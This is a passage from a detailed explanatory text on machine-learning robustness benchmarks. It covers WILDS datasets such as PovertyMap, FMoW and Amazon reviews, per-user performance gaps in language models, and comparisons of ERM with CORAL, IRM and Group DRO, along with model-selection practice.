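*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a later benchmark, covers only shifts over time. It has five datasets, including yearbook photos, news headlines and hospital records, in which models train on earlier data and are tested on later data. FMoW-Time, one of the five, reuses the WILDS images but adds the 2013–2015 images to the training data and tests on those from 2016 and 2017. ERM scored 58.1% on held-out images from the training years and 54.1% on the later ones, where none of the 12 other training methods beat it.

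The decline seems more abrupt than the gradual one Yao and colleagues describe. Accuracy in the worse of the two test years was 46.0%. Their average gives each year equal weight, so accuracy in the other year must have been about 62%, higher than in the training years. The 16-point drop from one year to the next may come partly from a different selection of places, not only from newer buildings.

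The 4-point average drop also looks minor compared with the WILDS result. FMoW-Time scores each year as a whole, so a large drop in performance in one region would barely change that average.

### Estimating wealth in new countries

Aid agencies rely on household surveys to find poor areas, but these are expensive, and most African countries go at least four years between national surveys. Researchers have therefore trained models to estimate wealth from satellite images in countries with surveys, hoping to use the models in countries without them.

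PovertyMap-WILDS covers 19,669 villages and urban neighbourhoods in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. Each image is 6.7 kilometres across and has eight channels, seven from the Landsat satellites and one recording light at night. The label is an index of household assets, which the data's original compilers calculated from survey answers. Unlike income, the index does not need correcting for inflation or exchange rates.

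Models are scored by the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. A constant error doesn't change the correlation, so a model that overestimated every village's wealth by the same amount would still score 1, even though an agency applying a fixed poverty line to its predictions would turn away people who qualified for help.

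An overall correlation can also be high simply because towns are richer than the countryside. Suppose half of the places are urban, with an average wealth of 1, and half are rural, with an average of −1, and that wealth has a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A model that could only tell urban from rural places would reach an overall correlation of 0.71 but a correlation of zero within each half. WILDS therefore calculates the urban and rural correlations separately and uses the lower one as the official score.

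The baseline is a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained with ERM:

| Places scored | Training countries | New countries | New countries, after training on all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Urban | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Rural | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Official score | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In new countries, the model's overall score falls by only 0.04, but its official score falls by 0.12. The official score falls further because much of what the model can still do there is tell towns from villages, which that score doesn't reward. The last column comes from a mixed-to-test comparison, in which the training set stayed the same size but included every country. In that comparison, the drop due to the shift is 0.15.

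Visible signs of wealth differ between countries. In Kenya and Uganda, metal roofs tend to mark richer households and thatched roofs poorer ones, but this may not hold elsewhere. Healthy crops may indicate a prosperous village in one climate but mean little in another. Night lights generally help, and removing them lowered the rural correlation in new countries by 0.06. But many rural areas are uniformly dark, so the lights cannot distinguish a poor village from a slightly less poor one.

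Some of the measured drop in performance may come from losing nearby labels rather than from moving to a new country. WILDS splits the villages of the training countries at random, so images in the training and ID test sets can show some of the same ground, and neighbouring villages tend to be similarly wealthy. A model can do well on such villages partly by memorizing the area. This probably also helps the model trained on all countries. Koh and colleagues accept this because memorizing becomes a sensible strategy as surveys cover more of a country. But for a country with a sparse survey, 0.60 may be too optimistic.

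The labels' locations are also imprecise, because the survey organizers shifted the published coordinates by up to 2 kilometres in towns and up to 10 in the countryside to protect privacy. An urban neighbourhood stays within its image, but a rural village can end up outside it, in which case the model has to predict from the surrounding land. This lowers rural scores in both old and new countries, so it is unlikely to explain the drop.

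### Five folds instead of repeated runs

PovertyMap-WILDS is small enough that researchers use five folds instead of repeating runs on the same data. Each fold divides the countries differently, with 13 or 14 for training, 4 or 5 for OOD validation and another 4 or 5 for OOD testing. Researchers train once per fold and average the five scores.

The baseline's official score of 0.45 has a standard deviation of 0.06 across the folds. Unlike the spread between runs on Camelyon17, this variation largely reflects differences in the data, because some sets of test countries resemble their training countries more than others do.

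Researchers should compare methods fold by fold, because the spread across folds can hide a consistent difference between methods. Suppose method A scores 0.37, 0.41, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.53 on the five folds, and method B scores 0.02 higher on each. The averages are 0.45 and 0.47, and both standard deviations are about 0.06, so a reader who saw only these figures might dismiss the difference as noise, even though B did better on every fold. Researchers should also repeat each fold with several seeds if they want to know how much of a difference is due to luck in training.

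An agency about to use such a model in one country can use the spread between folds as a rough guide to how far the result there could differ from the average. The spread probably underestimates that difference, because each fold averages over several countries.

### Adding coordinates

Both datasets record where each image was taken, but the baselines ignore the exact coordinates. Crasto and Rolf built models that convert latitude and longitude into a list of numbers, which adjusts how the network processes the image. They also trained the part that produces these numbers to predict the domain, such as the continent. The network then processes images from nearby places similarly, with no abrupt change at regional borders.

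On PovertyMap, this raised the official score from 0.45 to 0.57 (standard error 0.03). The best version used a location component that other researchers had pretrained on geotagged photos, which could have given it information about the test countries. But a version that learned about location only from the WILDS data reached 0.56, so the improvement did not require such information. On FMoW, where the researchers started from a fine-tuned CLIP model, accuracy in the worst region rose from 47.6% to 55.8%. In November 2025, the best scores on the WILDS leaderboards were 0.53 for PovertyMap and 51.8% for FMoW.

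Small differences between scores from different papers are less reliable. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers on large pretrained models for satellite data. It found 47 cases where papers reported scores at least 5 points apart for what they described as the same model on the same benchmark, and in 18 of these the gap was at least 10 points. Crasto and Rolf trained their own baselines, so their gains over ERM are more reliable than their lead over other teams' leaderboard entries.

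### Recent models in new places and seasons

Pretraining on huge archives of satellite images has not removed these drops. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner tested eight such models on 11 tasks, with shifts including time, place, scale and sensor. The models did around 20% worse under the shifts, whatever their size or training method. They were about as robust as general image models and even models with no pretraining on unlabelled images. The comparison pairs different datasets, so some of the 20% drop may come from harder data.

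The evidence on pretraining is mixed, though. In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) used five environmental tasks with global data and found that pretraining tended to make models more robust when labelled data were limited. In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026) found that specialized domain generalization methods performed weakly across regions, while ERM with CLIP was highly competitive. Their dataset emphasizes Africa and Oceania, according to QCRI, the Qatari computing institute that hosts its page.

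*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) applies a model that anyone can download without changing it, as a typical user would, whereas the studies above train and test models in the laboratory. The model, from NASA and IBM's Prithvi family, identifies 13 kinds of crop and land cover from three images taken on different dates. Its developers had fine-tuned it on about 5,000 samples from the United States. The researchers tested it at 37 sites in 12 countries. Accuracy averaged 65% in the United States, 55% in South America, 46% in Canada and 40% in Europe.

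The ranking depends on which score is used. By macro F1, Europe came second. Canada came last because a few types of land cover dominate its sites and the model missed the rarer classes. The researchers had to use a different reference map in each part of the world and translate its categories, so mismatched categories may account for some of the apparent errors.

Timing mattered as much as place. Crops often look alike on a single date, and a model tells them apart by how they green and ripen over the season. At eight sites, the researchers kept the place and the year fixed and compared images from the growing season with images from outside it. The table shows five of the sites, with accuracy and the model's average confidence in per cent:

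| Site | Accuracy in season | Confidence in season | Accuracy off season | Confidence off season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 84.4 | 84.6 | 35.9 | 76.0 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 76.1 | 77.9 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 69.0 | 74.9 | 43.3 | 61.9 |
| Comana, Romania | 43.0 | 61.6 | 18.7 | 61.0 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 56.2 | 58.9 | 53.2 | 56.0 |

Kolluru and colleagues conclude that part of the decline between continents may come from images that miss the local growing season. Poor timing can't explain all of it, since accuracy at the Romanian site was only 43% even with well-timed images. Unlike in FMoW, the shifts in time and location did not compound. Poor timing lowered accuracy by an average of 37 points at the four American sites and 17 at the four others, where accuracy started lower and had less room to fall, although the size of the timing error also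 varied between sites.

The confidence figures are more worrying for users. At Urbana the model was right about one time in ten but reported an average confidence of 56.5%. Across the eight sites, the model was wrong with at least 50% confidence on between 12% and 51% of the mapped area.

Another measure of uncertainty did rise off season at all eight sites. To calculate it, the researchers ran the model 20 times with random parts of its final layers switched off and measured how uncertain the averaged predictions were. A user would still struggle to set one alarm level for all sites, because Kearney's off-season value (0.76) was lower than the in-season value at Wichita Falls in Texas (1.05). The measure is most useful when the user already has an in-season result from the same site for comparison.

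It is safer to test for the expected shift before relying on a model. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), which draws on a project to map the world's crops, recommends withholding whole countries in one experiment and the most recent year in another. The FMoW result is a reason to withhold both in the same experiment. The paper also recommends adding local labels a few at a time to find out how many the model needs in a new place.

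### Using wealth maps to allocate aid

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, measured how wrong the wealth estimate for a given village might be, which an agency cannot learn from a good correlation. They used a newer model and about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Their wealth index runs from 0, for a household with none of the listed assets, to 100, for one with all of them. The model explained 75% of the variation in wealth (an R² of 0.75), which matches the best published results and implies a correlation of at least 0.87.

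The researchers then calculated a range for each neighbourhood, wide enough that 90% of the ranges would contain the true value. The median range was 28.7 points wide. Centred on the average neighbourhood, a range of that width runs from 18 to 47, or from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with a television and a refrigerator. This test kept neighbouring areas apart but did not hold out whole countries, so the errors in a new country could well be larger.

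Such errors matter when aid depends on a cut-off. With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's best estimates placed 20% of the poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it. Pettersson and colleagues developed a method that leaves doubtful cases undecided, which kept both error rates at 5% while classifying 69% of neighbourhoods.

They also simulated an aid programme in 17 countries, each time using a model trained without data from that country. Their procedure gives aid directly to neighbourhoods the model is confident are poor, withholds it from those the model is confident are not, and sends surveyors to the rest. Under the same limit on how many eligible neighbourhoods could miss out, it delivered more money per eligible neighbourhood on average than surveying everyone or paying everyone.

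That result depends on a small survey in the country itself, which the procedure uses to estimate the size of the model's errors there. The limit on missed neighbourhoods holds only if the surveyed places are representative of the rest. A survey from another country or an earlier decade would not ensure this, so the researchers advise agencies to budget for a small, recent survey wherever they use the model and to repeat it as conditions change. Even then, the limit applies to the country as a whole and could fail for a subgroup such as remote villages. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, likewise treats such maps as a complement to conventional poverty statistics, not a replacement.

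## Building a test from product reviews by new users

Companies often train a model on text from some of their customers and then use it on text from all of them. Amazon-WILDS tests how evenly such a model performs across people. The model predicts a product review's star rating, from one to five, from its text, and each reviewer is a domain. The dataset is one of the four hybrids in WILDS because the test reviewers are all new to the model and the score depends on the reviewers whose ratings it predicts poorly.

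Predicting the star rating of an Amazon review stands in for judging the sentiment of text that has no rating, such as emails to a help desk. As Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge, every Amazon review already comes with a rating, so nobody needs a model to predict it. The advantage of using reviews is that reviewers label their own text, so the dataset can have many labelled examples from each person.

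### How the team chose reviews and reviewers

Koh and colleagues started from a public collection of Amazon reviews and narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They removed reviews with no text or with more than 512 tokens, along with duplicate entries.
2. They kept the "30-core", the largest set in which every reviewer and every product has at least 30 reviews. Dropping a product can push one of its reviewers below 30, so the filter has to run until nothing more drops out.
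3. They removed reviews that contained HTML code, and reviews whose text was identical to another review by the same person or by someone else.
4. From the people who still had at least 150 reviews, they drew reviewers at random for each set.

| Set | Reviewers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,252 | 245,502 |
| ID validation | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
| ID test | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
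| OOD validation | 1,334 others | 100,050 |
| OOD test | Another 1,334 | 100,050 |

Each reviewer in a validation or test set has exactly 75 reviews there, while training reviewers have 196 each on average. The first version of the dataset had 5,008 training reviewers and about a million training reviews. The team probably reduced the training set as part of the speed-ups in version 1.1.

The filters make the test narrower than "new users" suggests. Someone with 150 distinct reviews writes far more of them than most customers, and a model that works for such people may not work for customers who rarely write reviews. The split separates reviewers but not products, so a test review can describe a product that also appears in the training reviews.

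### Accuracy at the 10th percentile

WILDS calculates a model's accuracy separately for each of the 1,334 test reviewers and uses the 10th percentile as the official score, so accuracy is lower than the score for about 133 reviewers. The measure comes from research on federated learning, in which a model trains across many users' devices and has to work on most of them.

Average accuracy can hide poor results for a small group of users. If accuracy fell by 20 points for the worst-served tenth of reviewers and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would fall by only 2 points. The 10th percentile can also miss failures, because accuracy for the 133 reviewers below it could drop to zero without changing the score. Using only the reviewer with the lowest accuracy would avoid this, but the result would then depend on one unusual person.

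The score is also coarse, moving in steps of 1.3 points because each person has 75 reviews. The baseline's published score of 53.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8, fits three runs in which the model got 40, 40 and 41 reviews right for the person at the 10th percentile. A method that appears to gain a point may have got just one more review right for one person.

### New and familiar reviewers

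The team trained the baseline with ERM by fine-tuning DistilBERT, the small language model it also used for CivilComments. Accuracy on new reviewers averaged 71.9% but ranged from 12% to 100% across reviewers. The 10th percentile across reviewers was 53.8%, 18.1 points below the average.

The ID test set shows how much of this gap comes from the reviewers being new. The table also includes results from the first version of the dataset, for which the team used the larger model BERT:

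| Version | Training reviewers | Tested on | Average (%) | 10th percentile (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1,252 | Familiar reviewers | 74.7 | 57.3 | 17.4 |
| Current | 1,252 | New reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| First | 5,008 | Familiar reviewers | 74.9 | 57.3 | 17.6 |
| First | 5,008 | New reviewers | 73.5 | 56.0 | 17.5 |

The gap is almost as large for people whose other reviews the model trained on, so it is not mainly caused by reviewers being new. The model does score lower on new reviewers, by 2.8 points on average and 3.5 at the 10th percentile. The random choice of reviewers is unlikely to explain this, since the average difference has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points and the two validation sets show a similar difference.

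The test domains are new by the WILDS definition, but they come from the same population as the training domains, so in one sense there is no shift. Sagawa and colleagues state that the distributions of reviewers in each split are identical, as expected from a random draw. Models still do worse on new reviewers because 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people contain much less information about how people in general write than the same number by 245,502 people would.

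If that is right, training on more people should reduce the drop in accuracy on new reviewers, and results from the first version of the dataset fit this. With four times as many training reviewers, accuracy on new reviewers fell by only 1.4 points on average and 1.3 at the 10th percentile. The larger model may also have helped. But neither the extra reviewers nor the larger model did much to narrow the gap between average and 10th-percentile accuracy, which stayed between 17 and 18 points.

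### How much of the gap luck can explain

Some reviewers will score badly by chance, because 75 reviews are a small sample. As an illustration, suppose that the model's true accuracy is 72% for everyone and that its errors are independent, like separate tosses of a weighted coin. The standard deviation of a reviewer's measured accuracy is then

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 75) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

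In a bell curve, the 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the average, so chance alone would put it near 65%. Chance would therefore account for about 6.6 of the 18 points. Koh and colleagues got 65.4% from a similar calculation.

It doesn't follow that removing the luck would shrink the gap by 6.6 points. Independent sources of variation combine through their squares, so a small source adds little to a large one. If measured accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 18.1 points implies a standard deviation of 14.1. Taking out the luck leaves

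√(14.1² − 5.2²) ≈ 13.1 points

With unlimited reviews from each person, the 10th percentile would then be about 55%, only slightly above the measured 53.8%, so most of the gap reflects lasting differences between reviewers. In the rejected Yelp data, which has only 25 test reviews per user, the same calculation raises the 10th percentile more, from 56% to about 61%.

Luck would also matter more in Amazon-WILDS if errors were not independent. When someone reviews ten similar phone cases in similar words, the model is in effect tested on the same review ten times. If reviews came in groups of three that the model always got right or wrong together, luck alone would put the 10th percentile of per-reviewer accuracy near 60%. Removing identical texts reduces this problem, but near-copies can remain.

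### Why some reviewers are hard to predict

Some people write reviews that say little about the rating they gave, and people also use the scale differently. Lasting differences in accuracy between reviewers can therefore arise without a flaw in the model. In one of the dataset's examples, a reviewer complains that the colour of some shoes fades very quickly but gives them five stars. In another, a reviewer says that a product works well but tilts forward a little, and gives it four. A model without information about the two reviewers' habits could reasonably predict a higher rating for the second review.

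The mix of star ratings does not explain the gap either. When the team gave each rating equal weight in training, accuracy at the 10th percentile fell to 52.0% and average accuracy to 68.6%.

An experiment on the first version of the dataset suggests that knowing a reviewer's habits would help. Among reviewers at or below the 10th percentile, the team chose the ten with the most reviews and fine-tuned a separate model on each person's other reviews. These models averaged 61.4% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for the ordinary model, although each was fine-tuned on fewer than 1,000 reviews.

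The 11.8-point gain is probably somewhat overstated. If the team picked the ten people using scores on the same reviews it used for the comparison, some of them were picked because the model scored low on their reviews by chance, which could account for up to about 3 points of the gain. The personal models may also have learned little more than which rating each person usually gives. They still scored about 12 points below the ordinary model's average for all new reviewers, so these people's reviews seem to be inherently harder.

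Koh and colleagues don't report a test-to-test comparison for the current version, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the test data being harder. They suggest methods that adapt predictions to each user. Such methods would need some rated text from the new user, which help desks usually lack, though a shop may have it.

### Splits by year and product category

The team also split the Amazon reviews by year and by type of product, and found smaller effects. For the split by year, it trained BERT on a million reviews from 2000 to 2013. Accuracy was 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2018, slightly higher than the 75.0% on the training reviews. The later reviews were evidently easier, because models trained on reviews from those later years did better still. The advantage of these models was largest in 2018, at only 1.1 points.

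For the split by product, the team trained a model on reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics, then tested it on 23 other categories. Accuracy was 75.4% on the four training categories. On the new categories, it ranged from 69.4% for luxury beauty products to 91.2% for gift cards, and it was higher than on the training categories in 18 of the 23.

The shift lowered accuracy on clothing, shoes and jewellery by 7.8 points, from the 83.0% reached by a model trained on that category to 75.2%. Here too, the simple comparison can mislead, since it seems to show no loss. The loss was 2.0 points for pet supplies, and smaller or absent for most other categories. Some of the models trained on a single category had far fewer than a million reviews to learn from, so the true losses could be larger.

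Variety in the training data helped. With the same number of training reviews, the model trained on four categories beat the one trained only on books in 20 of the 23 new categories, and its average across all 23 was 1.5 points higher. It had no advantage on the Kindle Store, which sells mostly books.

These results explain why WILDS uses the split by reviewer. The splits by year and by product category are more obviously shifts, but they reduce accuracy only slightly in most cases. The split by reviewer has a large gap in performance, though most of it would exist without any shift.

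### Recent evidence on unequal service

Researchers have recently tested whether large language models, which can predict a review's rating without training on examples, still work less well for some writers. In the study closest to Amazon-WILDS, *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) paired 22,918 hotel reviews by users from Taiwan with reviews by users from mainland China. The two reviews in each pair covered the same hotel, had similar lengths and fell in the same broad band of ratings. Six models, including GPT-4o, then predicted each review's rating on a scale from 1 to 10.

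When the reviews kept their original format, with separate fields for praise and complaints, three of the six models were significantly less accurate on the Taiwanese users' reviews. The other three showed no significant difference. The largest difference was 2.8 percentage points, for the biggest Llama 3 model (40.5% against 37.7%). When the researchers merged the fields into one paragraph, all six models did worse on the Taiwanese reviews, four of them significantly.

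Matching the hotels removes one source of difficulty that remains in Amazon-WILDS, but there are others. Tang and colleagues asked ten native speakers to guess the ratings of 100 reviews and excluded two who scored very low. Six of the remaining eight were also more accurate on the mainland reviews. The wording itself seems to matter a little. Machine-translating the Taiwanese reviews into Mainland Mandarin raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, although translation may also have simplified the text.

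In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) controlled the content more tightly. They had a language model translate Chinese users' requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. For each aspect of fluency they kept in the analysis, a one-level rise on a four-level scale improved the answers by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but requests with weak vocabulary or organization tended to get answers with the same weakness.

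Those effects are modest, and the evidence for them is indirect. The requests only imitate non-native writing, and another language model graded the answers. Its grades had a correlation of 0.55 with those of human judges. A request with poorly developed content may also give the model less information about what the user wants, so difficulty may again partly explain the worse answers.

Different models may also fail the same people. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested ten models on tasks rewritten in the styles of many simulated writers. Between 7% and 20% of these writers got consistently poor results from at least six of the models, regardless of the models' size, family or age. If real users follow the same pattern, switching models would not help many of those who get the worst results. The shared failures could also mean that the rewriting made some tasks harder for any reader.

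*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) cites earlier work that found differences in language models' factual accuracy and reasoning depending on who the user is or appears to be. Most of these studies compare groups, such as native and non-native speakers, whereas Amazon-WILDS scores a model on individual users. A model could perform equally well on average for two groups and still perform badly for a tenth of the people in each.

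## Training with domain labels and choosing which model to keep

ERM ignores the domain labels that come with every example in WILDS. Koh and colleagues compared it with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which use the labels. The only clear improvement was on CivilComments, and most of it came from sampling toxic comments more often.

### What each method minimizes

CORAL (correlation alignment) tries to make a network's features statistically alike in every domain. For each domain, it calculates the mean of every feature and the covariances, which measure how pairs of features vary together. It then minimizes

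average loss + λ × (squared differences in means and covariances, averaged over pairs of domains)

The researcher chooses λ, the weight of CORAL's penalty. If one hospital's slides are more purple than the others', a feature that responds to purple will have a higher mean there, and the penalty discourages the network from using it. But CORAL also penalizes legitimate differences, such as the difference in average features between a camera that mostly photographs turkeys and one that mostly photographs impala.

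IRM (invariant risk minimization) lets the features differ but requires the network's last layer, which predicts the label from them, to be the best one for every domain. Suppose that rocks appear with coyotes at one camera and with deer at another. The best classifier for the first camera would treat rocks as a sign of coyotes, and the best one for the second would treat them as a sign of deer, so IRM discourages the network from relying on rocks. Finding the best classifier for each domain at every step would be slow. The usual version instead multiplies the network's outputs by a number w and calculates how steeply each domain's loss changes at w = 1. If the shared classifier is already the best one for a domain, this slope is zero. IRM minimizes

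average loss + λ × (squared slope, averaged over domains)

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) has no penalty. It minimizes the average loss of whichever domain currently has the highest:

maximum over domains of (average loss in that domain)

In practice, it gives each domain a weight. At every step, it multiplies each weight by exp(0.01 × the domain's loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two domains start with equal weights and their losses stay at 1.0 and 0.2, the harder one has about 2.2 times the weight of the other after 100 steps. The weights only matter while there is loss left to reduce, and a large network can eventually fit nearly every training example, so Koh and colleagues stopped training early.

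### The 2021 results

The table gives the official score on each OOD test set, averaged over at least three runs. PovertyMap's scores are correlations and the others are percentages.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
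| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

(The team left out CORAL and IRM for GlobalWheat because they are hard to apply to a model that draws boxes.)

ERM scored highest on eight of the nine datasets with new test domains. The exception was iWildCam, where CORAL was 1.8 points ahead. That lead is weak evidence for CORAL, because it comes from three runs of each method and CORAL scored below ERM on the validation cameras (37.0 against 37.4).

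IRM's macro F1 on iWildCam was less than half of ERM's. Koh and colleagues suspect the cause is IRM's estimate of its penalty, which can be too low when a domain has few examples. The usual estimate multiplies the slopes from two separate halves of a domain's examples. Suppose a camera has only two photos, with slopes of +1 and −1. The average slope is 0, so the penalty should be 0. But with one photo in each half, the product is −1, and training can lower it further by making the slopes more different, which is the opposite of what IRM intends. They say this explanation needs further investigation.

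On Camelyon17, CORAL scored 10.8 points below ERM at the test hospital. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though scores varied widely between runs. Group DRO's gap of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. At the validation hospital, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all scored slightly higher than ERM (85.5% to 86.2%, against 84.9%). A developer who had only the validation results would have preferred CORAL or IRM, both of which did worse than ERM at the test hospital.

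The team treated each year as a domain in FMoW and each country as a domain in PovertyMap. Group DRO therefore concentrated on the year or country with the highest loss, but the official scores depend on the worst world region in FMoW and the weaker of the urban and rural results in PovertyMap. On Amazon, the three methods lost between 0.5 and 1.4 points, which is about one review or less for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

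### Why CivilComments was different

CivilComments has no new domains, and Group DRO was designed for this situation. All three methods need groups that do not overlap, but a comment can mention several identities. The team therefore formed four groups based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black people. It chose this identity because, once the labels were balanced, accuracy on non-toxic comments was lowest for those that mention Black people.

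| Method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Equal sampling | Toxic, non-toxic | 89.8 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Toxic, non-toxic | 90.2 | 69.1 |
| Equal sampling | Four groups | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| CORAL | Four groups | 88.7 | 65.6 |
| IRM | Four groups | 88.8 | 66.3 |
| Group DRO | Four groups | 89.9 | 70.0 |

Group DRO's best result is 14 points above ERM but only 0.8 above equal sampling of toxic and non-toxic comments. With five runs of each method, the 0.8-point difference is smaller than its standard error. Equal sampling by label also needs no information about identities, so it is much easier to apply.

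Training for CORAL and IRM also sampled equally from the four groups. Equal sampling without a penalty did about as well, so the penalties added no measurable benefit. The evidence on Group DRO is less clear, because it beat equal sampling by 3.8 points on the test set but by only 1.1 on the validation set.

Koh and colleagues also trained Group DRO with 512 groups, one for each combination of the label and the eight identities, but the results were similar to those with four groups. With the four groups, accuracy improved slightly on comments that mention Black people but fell on some others, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

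### Why the methods failed on new domains

Tuning mostly favoured weak penalties. Koh and colleagues tried penalty weights (λ) of 0.1, 1 and 10 for CORAL, and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM, then kept the value with the best validation score. On Camelyon17, FMoW and PovertyMap, they kept the smallest value for each method, 0.1 for CORAL and 1 for IRM. On Amazon, they kept 1 for both. Where the smallest value scored best, an even weaker penalty might have done better, and a penalty of zero leaves little more than ordinary training. The exception is CORAL on CivilComments, where they kept 10. They call this the lowest value, but it is the highest in the range they list for CORAL.

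Even with a penalty of zero, these methods would differ from ERM because they sample every domain equally often, regardless of how many examples it has. A photo from a camera with 10 photos would appear 100 times as often in training as a photo from a camera with 1,000. Equal sampling helped on CivilComments, where toxic comments were scarce. On iWildCam, it could lead a network to memorize the few photos from cameras with little data. Some of the damage may therefore come from the sampling rather than the penalties. The comparison also slightly favours ERM, because the team chose settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods.

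Small training batches are another difficulty. CORAL and IRM need several examples from a domain to estimate its statistics, so each batch covers only a few domains, with eight examples from each by default. An iWildCam batch has 16 photos, so it would cover two of the 243 training cameras. The network's last layer receives 2,048 features, which have about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances. Eight photos give a very poor estimate of these, so CORAL would measure large differences even between two sets of photos from the same camera.

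Koh and colleagues did not test how much the small batches mattered. Batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because CORAL did worst on Camelyon17, where a batch of 32 patches can include all three training hospitals.

Some of the methods were also designed for other settings. CORAL was designed to match training features to those of the test domain, using unlabelled data from that domain. Matching the features of three training hospitals to each other does not ensure that those of a fourth will match them. Group DRO limits the loss on any mixture of the training domains, but a new hospital is not such a mixture. IRM was designed for new domains, but it relies on finding a relation between features and labels that holds in every domain, and the training data cannot confirm that the relation will hold in a new one.

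Similar failures occur on other datasets. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ERM with eight other methods, including these three, on DomainBed, their new testbed of seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks and gave every method the same number of tuning attempts. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. They attribute ERM's strong results partly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which earlier comparisons had often lacked.

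### Choosing a model without the test domain

WILDS uses the OOD validation set both to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. For each combination of settings, the team kept the version with the best OOD validation score, then chose the best combination by the same score. To see whether this helped, it repeated the selection for ERM with ID validation data. These are the resulting scores on the OOD test sets:

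| Dataset | Chosen by ID validation | Chosen by OOD validation |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 67.9 |

(The FMoW and PovertyMap scores differ slightly from those in the main results.)

OOD validation never did worse, but its advantage is uncertain. The largest gain, 4.5 points on Camelyon17, has a standard error of about 2.5. On that dataset, OOD validation also lowered accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%. The standard deviation between runs there rose from 0.1 to 5.2 points, so some of the chosen models had become noticeably worse at those hospitals.

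Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite on DomainBed. They compared validation on held-out examples from the training domains with "leave-one-domain-out" validation, which works as follows:

1. Set aside one training domain, train on the others and score the model on the missing one.
2. Repeat this for each training domain and average the scores.
3. Choose the settings with the best average and train a final model on all the training domains.

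Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the move to a new domain, but ERM's average accuracy on the test domains was 63.8% with it and 67.0% with ordinary validation. Most of the difference comes from one synthetic dataset, Colored MNIST, where accuracy was 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 52.0% with ordinary validation. Across the other six datasets, accuracy averaged only about 0.8 points higher with ordinary validation.

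Koh and colleagues suggest that the results differ because WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, while DomainBed datasets have few, and these are often very different from each other, such as cartoons and photos. In a dataset with four domains, one is reserved for testing and leave-one-domain-out validation holds out another, so each trial model trains on only two. The best settings for training on two domains may not be the best for three. Performance on a single held-out domain may also be a poor predictor of test performance, since a model that does well on cartoons won't necessarily do well on sketches. WILDS avoids part of this problem by using separate validation domains, so the trial models train on the full training set.

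The two findings are therefore compatible. Someone with labelled photos from 30 extra cameras can probably use them to choose a model for other cameras. The decision is harder with slides from four hospitals, because a hospital used for validation can't be used for training, and validating on a single hospital may lead to choosing the wrong model, as it did for CORAL on Camelyon17.

Better model selection could improve accuracy more than a better training method. In DomainBed's version of the 2018 camera-trap data from Beery and colleagues, ERM scored 47.2% with ordinary validation and 52.7% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the model using labels from the test location. With ordinary validation, the best of the other eight methods gained only 2.1 points over ERM. Selection with test labels shows that better models were among the candidates, but it is not a fair way to score a method because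 a developer would not have those labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless its designers specify how to choose its settings.

### Rules for comparing methods

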